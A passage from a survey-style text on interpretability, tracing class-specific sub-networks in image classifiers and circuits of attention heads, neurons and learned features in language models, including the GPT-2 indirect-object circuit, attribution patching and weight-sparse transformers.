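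Csordás and colleagues don't report how many weights the CIFAR-10 classes share. They prefer to judge separation by accuracy, since nobody knows how much sharing to expect. They do report that two masks trained separately for the same pair of classes overlapped by 93%, which shows that the masks are reproducible but doesn't measure sharing between classes.

Masks can also create a new computation instead of revealing the original one, as Khakzar and colleagues showed with their perverse pruning algorithm. To check for this, Csordás and colleagues masked about half of a network's weights, in either the early or the late layers. Accuracy fell only slightly in almost every case, including the small CIFAR-10 network, so the masked layers still worked with the unmasked ones.

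The training procedure may still exaggerate the separation. When no training picture shows an airplane, the mask can reduce the loss by suppressing the "airplane" score without penalty. It may therefore remove weights that work against recognising the other nine classes, as well as weights those classes don't need.

Separate sets of weights can also do the same thing. In another experiment, Csordás and colleagues trained a fully connected network to calculate two sums, a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each. The network largely learned addition twice. Removing the weights for the first sum reduced accuracy on it to 20% but left accuracy on the second at 94%. A classifier might similarly learn one wheel detector for cars and another for trucks, so that each class had its own weights for the same job.

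A large network has room for such duplication when it has only ten classes to learn, and Csordás and colleagues limit their conclusion to networks with enough capacity for their data. The evidence for separate parts is therefore good for CIFAR-10 but much weaker for ImageNet. Ghorbani and Zou found class-specific filters in Inception-v3, but their search excluded the filters that mattered most to overall accuracy, so their result doesn't establish whether each class has a sub-network of its own.

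### Classes that combine different mechanisms

Even if a class had its own weights, the network might use them differently for different pictures. Earlier experiments gave signs of this, such as separate routes for different handwritten 0s and different gates for different groups of tench pictures. *NeuCEPT* (Vu, Nguyen and Thai, 2022) looks for these differences directly.

They record the network's activations on pictures of one class. In each layer, they look for the smallest set of neurons that contains all the layer's information about the class's output. Finding this set exactly is impractical, so they approximate it with a statistical method that controls how many of the selected neurons are wrong. They then choose a number of groups, sort the pictures into them by the activations of the selected neurons, and call each group a mechanism.

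Vu and colleagues chose to divide the pictures for Inception-v3's "bee" class into four groups. One group mostly showed a single bee, and another mainly showed a large flower or a bunch of flowers. One neuron was active for one of these two groups but not the other. A different neuron separated single goldfish from shoals. Neither was among the most active neurons for its class, so a method that selects neurons by average activation, like Alqahtani's, could easily miss both.

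A network's activations should differ between a picture of a bee and a picture of a flower, even if it reaches its answer in the same way for both. Vu and colleagues therefore tested the method on LeNet, which they trained to recognise ten digits and then retrained to classify them only as even or odd. If the retrained network still distinguished the individual digits, each answer should have five mechanisms. The groups matched the original digits best when there were five groups, and matched them less well in a network trained only on even and odd. In a similar test with CIFAR-10's animals and objects, the right number of groups was less clear.

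These tests suggest that the method can recover subclasses that a network has learned. They don't show that "bee" has exactly four mechanisms, because the researcher chooses the number of groups. Vu and colleagues leave open how closely the groups correspond to visual concepts such as a single fish or a shoal.

Their medical example shows why the differences matter. The network CheXNet detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, and 60.6% of its positive predictions in their sample were correct. The figure was 91.3% in one group of 180 X-rays but only 36.7% in another group of 150, where heat maps highlighted the edges of the image rather than the lungs. A single pathway for "pneumonia" would combine the reliable predictions with the unreliable ones.

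### Splitting a class into groups of neurons

*NeurFlow* (Cao, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) also works on one class at a time, but it groups neurons instead of pictures. It cuts pictures of the class into patches and describes each neuron by the 50 patches that activate it most. It starts from the class's output neuron and looks in the previous layer for the neurons whose removal would most change the output neuron's list of patches. Testing every combination would take too long, so it ranks neurons by a version of integrated gradients and keeps the top 16. It repeats this for each selected neuron, layer by layer.

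Next, they sort each neuron's patches into sets by how similarly the network represents them, and group neurons that have similar sets. A neuron that responds to two unrelated things can therefore belong to two groups. The result is a tree for the class, whose branches show how strongly one group influences another.

Cao and colleagues tested their neuron selection in ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet on 50 random ImageNet classes. Removing the selected neurons always reduced accuracy more than removing the same number of random ones. The gap was largest in one of GoogLeNet's last layers, where accuracy fell almost to zero without the selected neurons but hardly changed without the random ones. Keeping only the selected neurons also preserved accuracy much better than keeping random ones, although the results were less stable with 4 or 8 neurons than with 16.

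For the class "bee" in ResNet-50, researchers found one group of neurons for pink petals, one for green backgrounds and one for the bee itself. Most pictures that the network misclassified as bees strongly activated the petal and background groups. Removing the neurons in these groups changed the network's answer, while removing random neurons made almost no difference. The flower pictures that Vu and colleagues found may therefore reflect a real weakness, in which the network treats flowers as evidence for bees.

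The choice of method strongly affects which neurons make up a class's sub-network. Cao and colleagues used their own method and that of Vu and colleagues to select equal numbers of neurons for ten classes. The two selections shared only 49% of their neurons in ResNet-50 and 56% in GoogLeNet. Cao and colleagues' selection had more in common with one based on the contribution scores of Khakzar and colleagues, sharing 72% and 79% of its neurons.

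Grouping neurons helps when a class is too broad, but it doesn't show which parts the class shares with other classes. Cao and colleagues take all their patches from pictures of one class, so the tree for "bee" can't show whether the petal neurons also help the network recognise daisies.

### Tracing a concept across classes

Kwon and colleagues avoid this restriction by starting from a picture and tracing its concepts forwards. They select neurons whose activation on the picture is in the top 1% compared with other pictures. From each of these starting points, they look for connections to the next layer that meet two conditions:

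- **Influence:** setting the first neuron to zero causes an unusually large fall in the second neuron's activation.
- **Shared meaning:** the pictures that activate the two neurons most strongly overlap more than average. If 4 of the first neuron's top 10 pictures are also in the second neuron's top 10, the overlap is 0.4.

Kwon and colleagues repeat the search from each new neuron until they find no more connections. Every starting neuron produces its own circuit, which doesn't have to end at a class. When they applied the method to pictures of tanks, minibuses and moving vans, they found a common circuit for wheels. Daisies and peacocks shared a circuit for a radiating pattern. A search limited to minibuses could still find the wheel neurons, but they would appear to be part of a minibus circuit.

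To test the circuits, Kwon and colleagues removed all the neurons in a picture's circuits and measured the network's output score. They compared this with removing equal numbers of random neurons and of neurons outside the circuits. The averages for 100 ImageNet pictures were:

| Network | Intact | Circuits removed | Random neurons removed | Outside neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 17.17 | 6.41 | 15.66 | 16.12 |
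| ResNet-101 | 17.46 | 6.18 | 13.80 | 14.58 |
| VGG-19 | 20.94 | 12.93 | 19.03 | 19.93 |
| MobileNetV3 | 17.34 | 12.95 | 15.01 | 15.88 |

The circuits clearly contain neurons that the output depends on. But the test removes all of a picture's circuits together and measures one score, so it doesn't show that, say, the wheel circuit is responsible for wheels. The evidence for the individual concepts comes mostly from example pictures and a study with 33 participants. The participants rated the circuits' relevance to the picture at 3.65 out of 5 and how well circuits captured a concept common to several pictures at 4.45.

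The circuits can be told apart in one example, where ResNet-50 mistook a schipperke, a small black dog, for a soccer ball. Switching off a circuit related to soccer balls raised the score for the correct breed, as did doubling the activations in a circuit for black objects.

The two conditions also limit what the method can find. Kwon and colleagues count only connections that raise the next neuron's activation, so their circuits leave out inhibition. Connected neurons must also respond to many of the same pictures, so the method is better at following one concept through the network than at showing how several parts combine into something new. For example, a wheel detector may contribute to a car detector even if their top pictures hardly overlap. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that one concept may also be spread over several circuits.

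Methods that don't start from the class may be slightly worse at ranking connections by their effect on the output. In the last block of ResNet-50, an earlier method that extracts a single circuit tied to the class did slightly better at this. A circuit built around the class is a natural choice for predicting the class score, even if it doesn't show which concepts contribute to that score.

### One sub-network for each picture

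The narrowest option is to extract a separate sub-network for each input. *SPADE* (2023) does this by pruning a trained network for one picture, using altered copies of that picture. It removes the same share of weights from each layer for every picture, but which weights it removes varies. *SPADE* warns that pruning can substantially change a network's circuitry and predictions, so the choice of pruning method matters.

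The more precise version took about 16.5 minutes per picture. A faster version took about 23 seconds but was slightly less accurate, and further changes cut the average for ResNet-50 to about 3 seconds.

A sub-network for one picture of a bee doesn't describe how the network recognises bees in general. But researchers could extract a sub-network for every picture in the class and see whether the sub-networks form one group, several or none, without assuming that the class has a single pathway. Extracting them for the 50 validation pictures of an ImageNet class would take about 14 hours with the precise version of *SPADE* and 20 minutes with the faster one.

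## Neurons and circuits in language models

A language model continues a text by giving a score, called a logit, to every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary, and has no fixed list of classes to explain one by one. "Mary" can be the right next token for many unrelated reasons, so a single pathway for "Mary" would explain little. Researchers therefore choose a task, such as making a verb agree with its subject, or a single prompt, and look for the circuit that handles it.

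Researchers who look for circuits usually define a task by pairing each text with an altered version. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB*, a benchmark for circuit-finding methods, that the altered version largely determines what the task is. If it replaces one name with a random name, the circuit has to explain why the model prefers the right name to the random one.

Language models also have different parts from the classifiers in the previous sections. Most are transformers, which keep a list of numbers, the residual stream, for each token in the text. Attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones. Each head computes a query for the current token and a key for each token it can read from, attends most to the tokens whose keys match the query, and copies information (the values) from them. MLP blocks work on one token at a time and contain a layer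 of hidden neurons much like those in the classifiers. Heads and MLP blocks both add their output to the residual stream, so any part can directly affect any later part.

Searching over neurons means searching a much larger set than searching over heads and MLP blocks. The models that Li and Subramani studied have 234 to 1,188 heads and MLP blocks, but 229,376 to 350,208 MLP neurons.

### More features than neurons

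Many neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, which Elhage and colleagues described in 2022. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons by assigning each feature a combination of neurons. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka accordingly define a feature as a direction in a network's activation space, which may or may not coincide with one neuron.

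Suppose that two neurons, n1 and n2, have to represent three topics. Legal text gives them activations of 1 and 0, cooking gives 0 and 1, and football gives 1 and 1. The next layer can still tell the topics apart:

- legal = ReLU(n1 − n2)
- cooking = ReLU(n2 − n1)
- football = ReLU(n1 + n2 − 1)

This works as long as a text has only one topic. A text about both law and cooking also gives activations of 1 and 1, so the network would misclassify it as football. Superposition therefore suits features that rarely occur together.

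Single-neuron scores are also less reliable when a neuron affects more than one topic. Ablating n1 makes legal text undetectable and makes football text look like cooking. Its score therefore combines damage to two topics, and neither would be a good label for the neuron.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small, separate network meant to recover the features. It is trained on a model's recorded activations, and it turns them into a longer list of features, then rebuilds the activations from that list. Training rewards accurate rebuilding with few active features. In the example, the three formulas could serve as the first half of an SAE, and the second half would turn "football" back into activations of 1 and 1. A transcoder is similar, but it learns to reproduce an MLP block's output from the block's input. Researchers call the learned set of features a dictionary.

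By mid-2024, researchers were using sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to extract features from models with billions of parameters, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Many researchers had by then stopped using the neuron as their unit of analysis. But Barez and colleagues also list weaknesses of the feature dictionaries that SAEs learn: some features never activate, some duplicate others, and retraining from a different random start can produce different features.

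### The indirect-object circuit

The best-known circuit in a language model is made of attention heads, not neurons or learned features. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes texts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. Across more than 100,000 such sentences, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56 logits.

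That figure is based only on which of the two names scores higher. When Mueller and colleagues let the model generate its answer, it was right 92% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which still uses the task as a test bed, measured 79.7% accuracy on its own set of sentences.

Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 heads, in seven groups:

| Kind of head | What it does in the example |
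|---|---|
| Previous token | Records at "went" that the token before it was "John" |
| Duplicate token | Attends from the second "John" to the first and signals the repetition |
| Induction | Attends from the second "John" to "went", which also reveals where the first "John" was |
| S-inhibition | Brings this information to the end of the sentence and turns the name movers' attention away from "John" |
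| Name mover | Attends to "Mary" and copies it to the output |
| Negative name mover | Lowers the score of the name it attends to |
| Backup name mover | Copies the name if the name movers are missing |

They found these heads by working backwards from the output with a method called path patching. They ran the model on the original sentence but replaced one head's contribution along a chosen route with its contribution from a sentence containing three random names. All other routes kept their normal values. If the model's preference for "Mary" fell sharply, the route carried information needed for the task.

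The first search covered direct routes from each head to the output and found the three name movers. These attended to the indirect object with an average weight of 0.59. In a separate test, they put the name they received among the top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The next search, for heads that affected the name movers' queries, found the four S-inhibition heads. Repeating the search from those heads led to the duplicate token and induction heads, and repeating it from the induction heads led to the previous token heads.

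A list of important heads would have left out much of this. The S-inhibition heads' place in the circuit shows that they help to produce "Mary" by changing where other heads attend. Someone who examined them in isolation might conclude that they represent John, because they attend strongly to the second "John". Much of what they pass on is a position rather than a name. When Wang and colleagues altered the position information coming from the duplicate token and induction heads, the preference for the right name fell by at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads. Changing the name but keeping its position had less than 8% of that effect.

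An ablation ranking would also have underrated the name movers. Removing all three together reduced the preference for the right name by only 5%, because eight backup heads took over. This is the redundancy discussed earlier, but only four of the backups behaved much like name movers before the removal. Others normally did something else, such as attending equally to both names. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned to compensate for missing parts because it was trained with dropout, but they did not test this.

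The circuit also suggested a way to make the model fail. If the model finds the answer by rejecting the repeated name, a second mention of Mary should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day", and the model then rated the wrong name as more likely 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of John instead produced an error rate of only 0.4%, so the added length did not explain the increase. They concede that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

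### What the circuit leaves out

When researchers replaced the outputs of the other heads with averages, the 26-head circuit preserved 87% of the model's preference for the right name. That score depends on how the other parts are removed (see the section on removal tests), and even a circuit with a high score can be missing parts. A smaller version without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 logits of the full model, while the 26-head circuit missed by 0.46.

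Wang and colleagues therefore added a stricter test, called completeness. They removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compared the results. If the circuit contains everything the model uses, performance should change by the same amount in both. Removing random sets of heads produced only small differences, but when they searched for the worst case, they found sets whose removal made the two differ by 3.09 logits, or 87% of the model's original preference. The model evidently has ways of doing the task that the circuit doesn't include.

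The circuit also leaves out the MLP blocks, all of which Wang and colleagues left running. Removing any one block except the first did little harm, but removing every block after the first made the model unable to do the task. The circuit explains in detail how attention moves names around, but it does not explain what any single neuron contributes.

### Scoring connections

In activation patching, researchers replace one part's activation with its value from an altered text and measure the change in the output. Path patching is a special case that tests a single connection by changing only what one part supplies to another. Both require a separate run for every part or connection, which is too slow for large models.

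Attribution patching estimates the effect from a gradient instead:

effect ≈ (a′ − a) × ∂m/∂a

Here a is the part's activation on the original text, a′ is its activation on the altered text, and m is the output measure, such as the difference between two logits. One backward pass gives the gradients for all parts. For a connection, the calculation multiplies the change in the sending part's output by the gradient of m with respect to the receiving part's input.

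The estimate can be poor where the network is not linear. Suppose that m = ReLU(a − 2) and that patching changes a from 3 to 0. The true effect is −1, because m falls from 1 to 0. The gradient at a = 3 is 1, so the formula gives 1 × −3 = −3. Averaging the gradient between 3 and 0 corrects the error. The gradient is 1 for a third of the distance and 0 for the rest, so its average is 1/3, and the estimate becomes 1/3 × −3 = −1. This method applies the integrated-gradients idea behind conductance to patching.

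Mueller and colleagues compared these methods on four tasks. For circuits of increasing size, they measured faithfulness, scaled so that 0 matches a model with every part replaced and 1 matches the full model. Their score is the average distance from 1 over all sizes, so lower is better. These results are for the indirect-object task (IO) and for the harder half of ARC, a set of school science questions:

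| Method | GPT-2 small, IO | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, IO | Llama-3.1 8B, IO | Llama-3.1 8B, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random connections | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of connections | 0.02 | 0.49 | too slow | too slow |
| Gradient, connections | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Averaged gradient, connections | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Gradient, whole parts | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.69 |

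Exact patching did not always perform best, although it measures each connection's true effect. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples to save time. Like the gradient methods, it also tests connections one at a time, so it can miss those that matter only in combination.

The class-pathway studies left open whether choosing connections works better than choosing parts. In the last row, choosing connections did better by a wide margin. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, which counts selecting a part as selecting all its outgoing connections, so a list of parts quickly reaches the limit on connections.

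The best scores, which are almost perfect, average over circuits of every size up to the complete model, so circuits with fewer than 1% of the connections could fail entirely and add only about 0.01 to the score. The methods did less well on a network trained to contain a known indirect-object circuit. The best one reached an AUC of 0.81 at telling the circuit's connections from the rest, and exact patching scored 0.28, worse than guessing. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a later competition on the same benchmark, reports gains from combining several methods and from discarding parts whose effects were unstable.

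### Learned features as parts

If superposition makes individual neurons uninterpretable, a circuit of neurons should be uninterpretable too. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic responded with attribution graphs, which are built from learned features instead of neurons. They trained cross-layer transcoders to replace the model's MLP blocks, then traced how the active features influenced one another and the output on a single prompt. For a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, one graph linked features for Dallas to features for Texas, and those to the answer, Austin.

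These graphs describe behaviour in commercial models that the indirect-object work could not describe. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this but object that the graphs don't fully explain why attention heads attend where they do. They add that the general connections between features are noisy, so a clean graph requires a separate calculation for each prompt. Each graph therefore covers only one input, as in Distillation Guided Routing for image classifiers. They also note that earlier circuits of SAE features needed thousands of features and hundreds of thousands of connections.

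Any graph of learned features also depends on the dictionary. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-length treatment of deep learning theory, describes a trade-off between neurons and learned features. Neurons are built into the model but may be polysemantic. Learned features may be more meaningful, but they come from the researcher's training procedure, so a feature graph is a hypothesis about the computation. A dictionary also reconstructs the activations imperfectly, and the graph includes the remainder as an error term that nobody can interpret.

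A second part of MIB tested whether learned features isolate one step of a computation better than what Mueller and colleagues call neurons. To add 17 and 25, for example, a model might store the fact that the last digits carry a 1. Researchers pick the features they believe store this and replace their values with those from 30 + 47, where nothing carries. If they picked correctly, the answer should change from 42 to 32. In such tests, SAE features did no better than neurons. The best method, distributed alignment search, learns the right directions from examples of the step to be isolated.

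This result is disappointing for SAEs, but it doesn't quite support neurons either, because Mueller and colleagues use "neuron" for any single number in a hidden vector, including numbers in the residual stream that are not the output of a non-linear function.

### The case for neurons

A network can encode information without giving each piece its own neuron. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* with a code for pairs of letters. If A is 1, B is 2 and C is 3, the pair CA becomes (3, 1), and each number stands for one letter. A network could instead store the sum and difference, (4, 2). A later layer could easily recover the letters, but neither number now corresponds to a letter, so anyone who examined the numbers one at a time would miss a simple structure.

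Nothing in the residual stream favours lining features up with individual dimensions. Inside an MLP block, a non-linear function acts on each neuron separately, which encourages features to line up with neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to neurons because they used the MLP block's output, which comes after this function and mixes the neurons together.

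They tested this on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, using sentence beginnings such as "The secretaries near the cars", which the model should continue with "have" rather than "has". They ranked the model's parts by estimated effect, kept the highest-ranked ones, and set the rest to their averages. Circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP outputs at similar faithfulness.

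SAE features still had a small advantage over neurons until Arora and colleagues changed the way they estimated effects. Their method, relevance patching, treats the non-linear steps as fixed at their values on the current text, so a single backward pass can divide the output among the neurons. With this method, neurons matched SAE features without any dictionary. About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness, and removing them destroyed nearly all of the behaviour.

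The connections were much less compact. The 1,000 highest-ranked neurons gave Arora and colleagues up to 500,000 candidate connections per example, and they needed about a tenth of these, or tens of thousands, to exceed 80% faithfulness. Even when a model uses relatively few neurons for a task, there can be too many connections between them for a person to read.

Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas experiment on the version of Llama trained for conversation. After they excluded 12 neurons by hand, their method selected 257. From these they picked 23 with meaningful automatic descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Multiplying a group's activations by a chosen factor changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for instance, made the model name the capitals of other states.

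Adjusting one neuron from the "say a capital" group could make the model name the state instead of its capital for most of 50 similar questions. These interventions support the labels, but the 23 neurons were picked by hand and make up a tenth of the circuit. The roles of the other 234 remain unexplained, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

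In a broader comparison, Li and Subramani found that neuron circuits were much more specific to their tasks than circuits of heads and MLP blocks. Removing a task's own neuron circuit lowered accuracy by 29.4 percentage points more than removing another task's, or 26.8 points more with relevance patching. They tried SAE features only in Gemma-2-2B, where features had no clear advantage over neurons. The difference between the two removals was 28.3% of normal accuracy for features and 29.7% for neurons, and feature circuits varied almost as much as neuron circuits from one example to the next.

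One reason for the similarity may be that many learned features correspond to single neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) identifies transcoder features that read from and write to the model in the same directions as a single neuron and are active when that neuron is. Other features have no such counterpart, so the dictionary does add something to the individual neurons. But with a change to the training, these features became combinations of a few neurons, with little loss of accuracy.

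Neurons also have the practical advantage of already being in the model. A researcher can switch one off or retrain its weights directly, whereas a change to a learned feature has to pass back through a dictionary. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and using circuits, prunes, compresses and retrains models by acting on individual neurons and head channels, so a neuron circuit can identify exactly which units to change. Changing them may still affect other tasks, because a polysemantic neuron can serve more than one.

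### Models trained to have few connections

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead changed the model itself to make its circuits readable. During training, they repeatedly set all but the largest weights to zero, until as few as one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which discourages the network from spreading a concept over many neurons.

The researchers trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple choices, such as whether to close quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. To find each circuit, they trained a mask that switched off as many individual neurons and channels as possible while the model still did the task well. Counting each weight as one connection, the circuits had on average about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in an ordinary model with the same overall performance.

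The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and nine connections. One neuron in the first MLP block is active for any opening quotation mark, and a second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. The circuit alone does the task almost perfectly, and removing it severely damages performance.

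Another circuit counts how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the whole text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and cause the model to fail. It did fail, as did ordinary models of similar ability. Predicting this failure tests the explanation better than a high faithfulness score does, because the failure lay outside the examples used to find the circuit.

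Even single weights are easier to explain in weight-sparse models, where most weights are zero. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights have an understandable role, far more than in ordinary models.

Gao and colleagues estimate that these specially trained models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of comparable ability, and they don't expect the method to reach the most capable models. Some concepts were still spread over several neurons, especially in harder tasks. A circuit found this way also explains only the specially trained model, not the ordinary one. The image classifiers that researchers retrained to produce pathways have the same limitation.

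Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside an ordinary one, with small networks that translate activations between them. When they changed the sparse model's signal for which quotation mark to use and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other mark. A second example worked less well, and they describe the results as preliminary.

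### Circuits that combine neurons and heads

The share of behaviour that each circuit explains depends on what the researchers left running:

| Circuit | Model | Size | Behaviour preserved | Left running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, indirect objects | GPT-2 small | 26 heads | 87% | All MLP blocks |
| Arora and colleagues, verb agreement | Llama 3.1 8B | About 200 neurons | Nearly all | Attention |
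| Arora and colleagues, Dallas | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 257 neurons, 23 interpreted | Not measured | Everything, with some neurons adjusted |
| Gao and colleagues, quotation marks | Weight-sparse model | 12 parts, 9 connections | Nearly all | Nothing outside the circuit |

The 13% missing from the first circuit and the almost complete result for the second are not comparable, because the first result includes contributions from every neuron in the model and the second includes contributions from every head.

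Researchers can also identify the wrong parts of a network if they leave out one kind of component. When Li and Subramani removed the neuron circuit for the indirect-object task, accuracy did not change. Wang and colleagues' results suggest this is because attention heads perform much of the computation for the task, and a circuit made only of MLP neurons can't include them.

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) analyses both single neurons and a sub-network. Its circuit for subject-verb agreement has 18 neurons and one attention head. Relevance patching and other tests on single neurons first identified 21 candidates. When these were tested as a group, three made almost no difference to the circuit's necessity or sufficiency, so they were removed as redundant.

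The remaining neurons' roles depend on their positions. At the subject, "amplifier" neurons strengthen the signal for singular or plural. The attention head carries that signal to the verb's position, where one group of neurons promotes the right verb form and another seems to oppose it. Scores for the neurons helped to narrow the search, but their roles became clear only from their positions and connections. The circuit may not be the smallest or most accurate one possible, since the search removed neurons one at a time and could have missed a better combination.
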